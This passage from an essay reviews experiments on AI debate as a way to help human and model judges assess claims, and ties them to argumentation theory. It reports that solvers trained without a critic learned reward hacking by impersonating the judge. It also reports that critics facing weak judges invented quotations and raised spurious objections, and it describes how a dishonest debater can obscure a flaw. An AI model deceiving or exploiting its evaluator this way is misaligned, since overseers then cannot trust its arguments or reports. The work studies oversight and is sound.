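Early results depended on what the judge could see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who couldn't read a text that the debaters could quote. Kenton and colleagues found less benefit the same year when judges had the same information as the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported gains from training the debaters, but its judge couldn't read the text either. Experiments that hide the text provide little evidence about whether opponents help people recognise bad arguments, because an opponent can help just by quoting a passage the judge hasn't seen.

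Later experiments used claims that judges already had beliefs about. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged claims such as "homemade cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical ones". In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources and answering the judge's questions. In the comparison condition, which researchers call consultancy, a single model argued for an assigned answer that was wrong about half the time.

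*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each of the 507 participants took part in one of five conditions, including debate and consultancy. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements before and after each procedure.

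| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear for people with mainstream views but not statistically significant for sceptics. Among judges who started with the right answer, only 49% kept it when a lone consultant argued against it. In the debates, one model always argued for the wrong answer, but at least 80% of these judges kept the right one, whether their initial confidence was low, moderate or high. The opponent seems to have prevented much of the harm a misleading argument could do.

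The improvement in Carro and colleagues' experiment is statistically significant but harder to interpret. The debate group started nearly nine points below the 50% expected from guessing, so if everyone had ignored the debate and guessed again, accuracy would still have risen by about half the actual gain on average. Final accuracy was only 57.6%.

Carro and colleagues did find ways to get more accurate answers from the same judges. Across the debate and group discussion conditions, judges who reported at least 75% confidence after the debate were right 74% of the time. When the researchers combined separate judgements in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another gave no additional benefit.

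As in Wen and colleagues' experiments, the judges only had to choose the right answer, so the results don't show whether they noticed derailed moves.

### Debates before model judges

Carro and colleagues got much less consistent results with model judges. After reading debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%, which is about chance. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but this change wasn't statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models already knew many of the facts, so they had little to learn from the debates.

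*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when a critic helps a weaker judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed, and both argued their positions. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. Because the critic could agree, it resembled the antagonist of a critical discussion more than a party in court.

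They compared this with a version in which only the proposer argued. The second column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The other columns show the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it checked the solution for itself.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Change in macro F1, points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
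|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to check. The judges in the last two rows tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it. But their critics were also no better than they were at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so these five pairs can't show which condition matters more.

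In the three successful pairs, the judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, while their rate of rejecting correct ones hardly changed. Judges who had merely become stricter would also have rejected more correct solutions. This distinction matters because the F1 score can improve without the judge becoming more discerning, as a reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online account of the work, pointed out. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who approves 90% of them at random has a macro F1 of about 0.40, and one who approves half at random scores 0.50.

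Elasky and colleagues found that rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement added no measurable benefit, which suggests a shorter procedure of one answer, one critique and a verdict. However, they didn't train any of the models to win, and their critics mostly erred by failing to object rather than by inventing objections, so the proposer had little to rebut.

### What a critic learns by winning

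Training changes how critics behave. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the simpler version, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't use them for training in either version.

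Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic, this behaviour didn't develop and the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic (74.7% vs. 72.6%), but it lasted. A model rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3%.

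The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to quibble about ambiguous wording in the problem. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, as one would expect, since it gained only when the judge ruled against the solver.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and shortening its replies, the critic relied mainly on bluffs. It routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Attributing a statement to someone who didn't make it breaks the standpoint rule. This result is probably the closest any of these experiments comes to the drift argument's prediction, since the critic's reward depended only on convincing the judge. But Kenton and colleagues base their description of the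 bluffs on a partly automated reading of examples, and don't report how many derailed moves the critic made before and after training.

The weakened judge did better when the solver could reply, although the solver's replies also used capital letters and accusations. Rebuttals may therefore be worth adding when the critic has learned to make things up, even though they didn't help in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

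The researchers also had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, because the judge favoured longer arguments and a critic with no limit wrote at length and won almost every time. The limits prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, models trained through debate will exploit the judge by default. They report that Wells and colleagues, in similar experiments, found that solvers became more accurate but critics misled the judge with spurious objections.

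Finding a flaw and convincing the judge of it were also separate skills. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. An opponent who can tell that the chatbot has misreported Ben's concession may still fail to persuade the evaluator.

### Flaws that neither side can find

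Sometimes a critic knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. It affects debates in which one side breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other chooses one to challenge. The first side then breaks that claim down, and the process repeats until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check.

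*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes, but a dishonest debater claims it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both sides can use a quick test to find that the number isn't prime, so they know that at least one of these claims is false. To find out which, the opponent would have to factorise the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The opponent therefore has to guess a range, and will probably choose one that contains no factor.

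In a critical discussion, Ben could cite the quick test against the standpoint itself and keep his doubt until Anna dealt with the test, without having to guess where the mistake is. The debate format puts him at a disadvantage by making him locate the mistake.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the side making the claim chooses which part of it to examine. This side, the "prover", breaks the claim into parts, and an "estimator" gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten parts is false, neither side can tell which, and the estimator rates each part 90% likely to be true. The prover will probably pick a true part, in which case the estimate is off by only ten points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error is at most one point. The prover's reward depends on the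 size of these errors, so it gains little from hiding the flaw.

The guarantee that an honest prover can win requires two assumptions. First, for nearly all questions, the prover must be able to answer every smaller claim that comes up. Second, the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in its parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

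If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, critics would have to overturn a quarter of those favourable studies to remove the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. An argument with 200 steps that all have to be right has a ρ of 200. A 0.5% chance of error at each step could then make the conclusion certain to fail, if no two errors ever occurred together.

The protocol works poorly for such chains. With d levels of subdivision, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For three levels, this minimum is 1 in 256 if ρ is 4, but about 1 in 1.6 billion if ρ is 200. An honest prover with a correct but unstable argument may therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones, and the estimator's protection against a dishonest prover doesn't depend on stability.

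That protection limits the prover to splitting a claim into only a few parts at a time, because the estimator's computation in the proof grows more than eightfold with each added part. The results also assume that the human judge answers the smallest questions correctly and that training leads both models to nearly optimal strategies. A July 2026 version corrects an error in how the original main theorem defined stability.

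### Asking instead of opposing

Critical questions could expose some of the flaws an opponent would, without giving anyone an incentive to win. If the council's chatbot compares the town with a seaside resort, a list of questions would remind the evaluator to ask whether the two differ in any way that matters. An opponent might supply a fact that the list can't, such as that most of the resort's visitors arrive by train, but might also invent a quotation.

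The usual critical questions also apply only to argument schemes. To catch a false claim that someone has already agreed, evaluators would need questions based on the soundness conditions for an appeal to a concession, such as "Where did Ben accept this, and was it exactly this claim?"

The consultancy experiments offer some indirect evidence about questioning. Judges could question the lone model, but their accuracy did not improve overall in either Rahman and colleagues' experiment or Carro and colleagues'. Elasky and colleagues also let model judges ask questions in preliminary tests and found no significant effect on accuracy. Letting judges ask whatever they like is evidently not enough, especially when the model answering is arguing to win. Questions chosen to fit the argument might work better. Researchers could test this by giving such questions to only some evaluators and having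 all of them judge sound and derailed versions of the same moves.

*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025) proposes that language models should themselves encourage this kind of scrutiny. Drawing on van Eemeren's work, among others, it argues that conversational tools should strengthen users' critical thinking instead of replacing it, and that designers should pay less attention to the finished argument and more to the process of arguing. It is a position paper with examples and design principles, and it calls for measures of success that take users' critical thinking into account.

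A chatbot of this kind might tell Ben about the eight good Saturdays and then ask what else could have brought in customers. That could lead him to the discount vouchers and to a better objection. A developer who rewarded the chatbot only for changing people's minds would train it not to ask such questions. The developer would also have to reward it when Ben found a real weakness in the case, even if he then decided against the closure.
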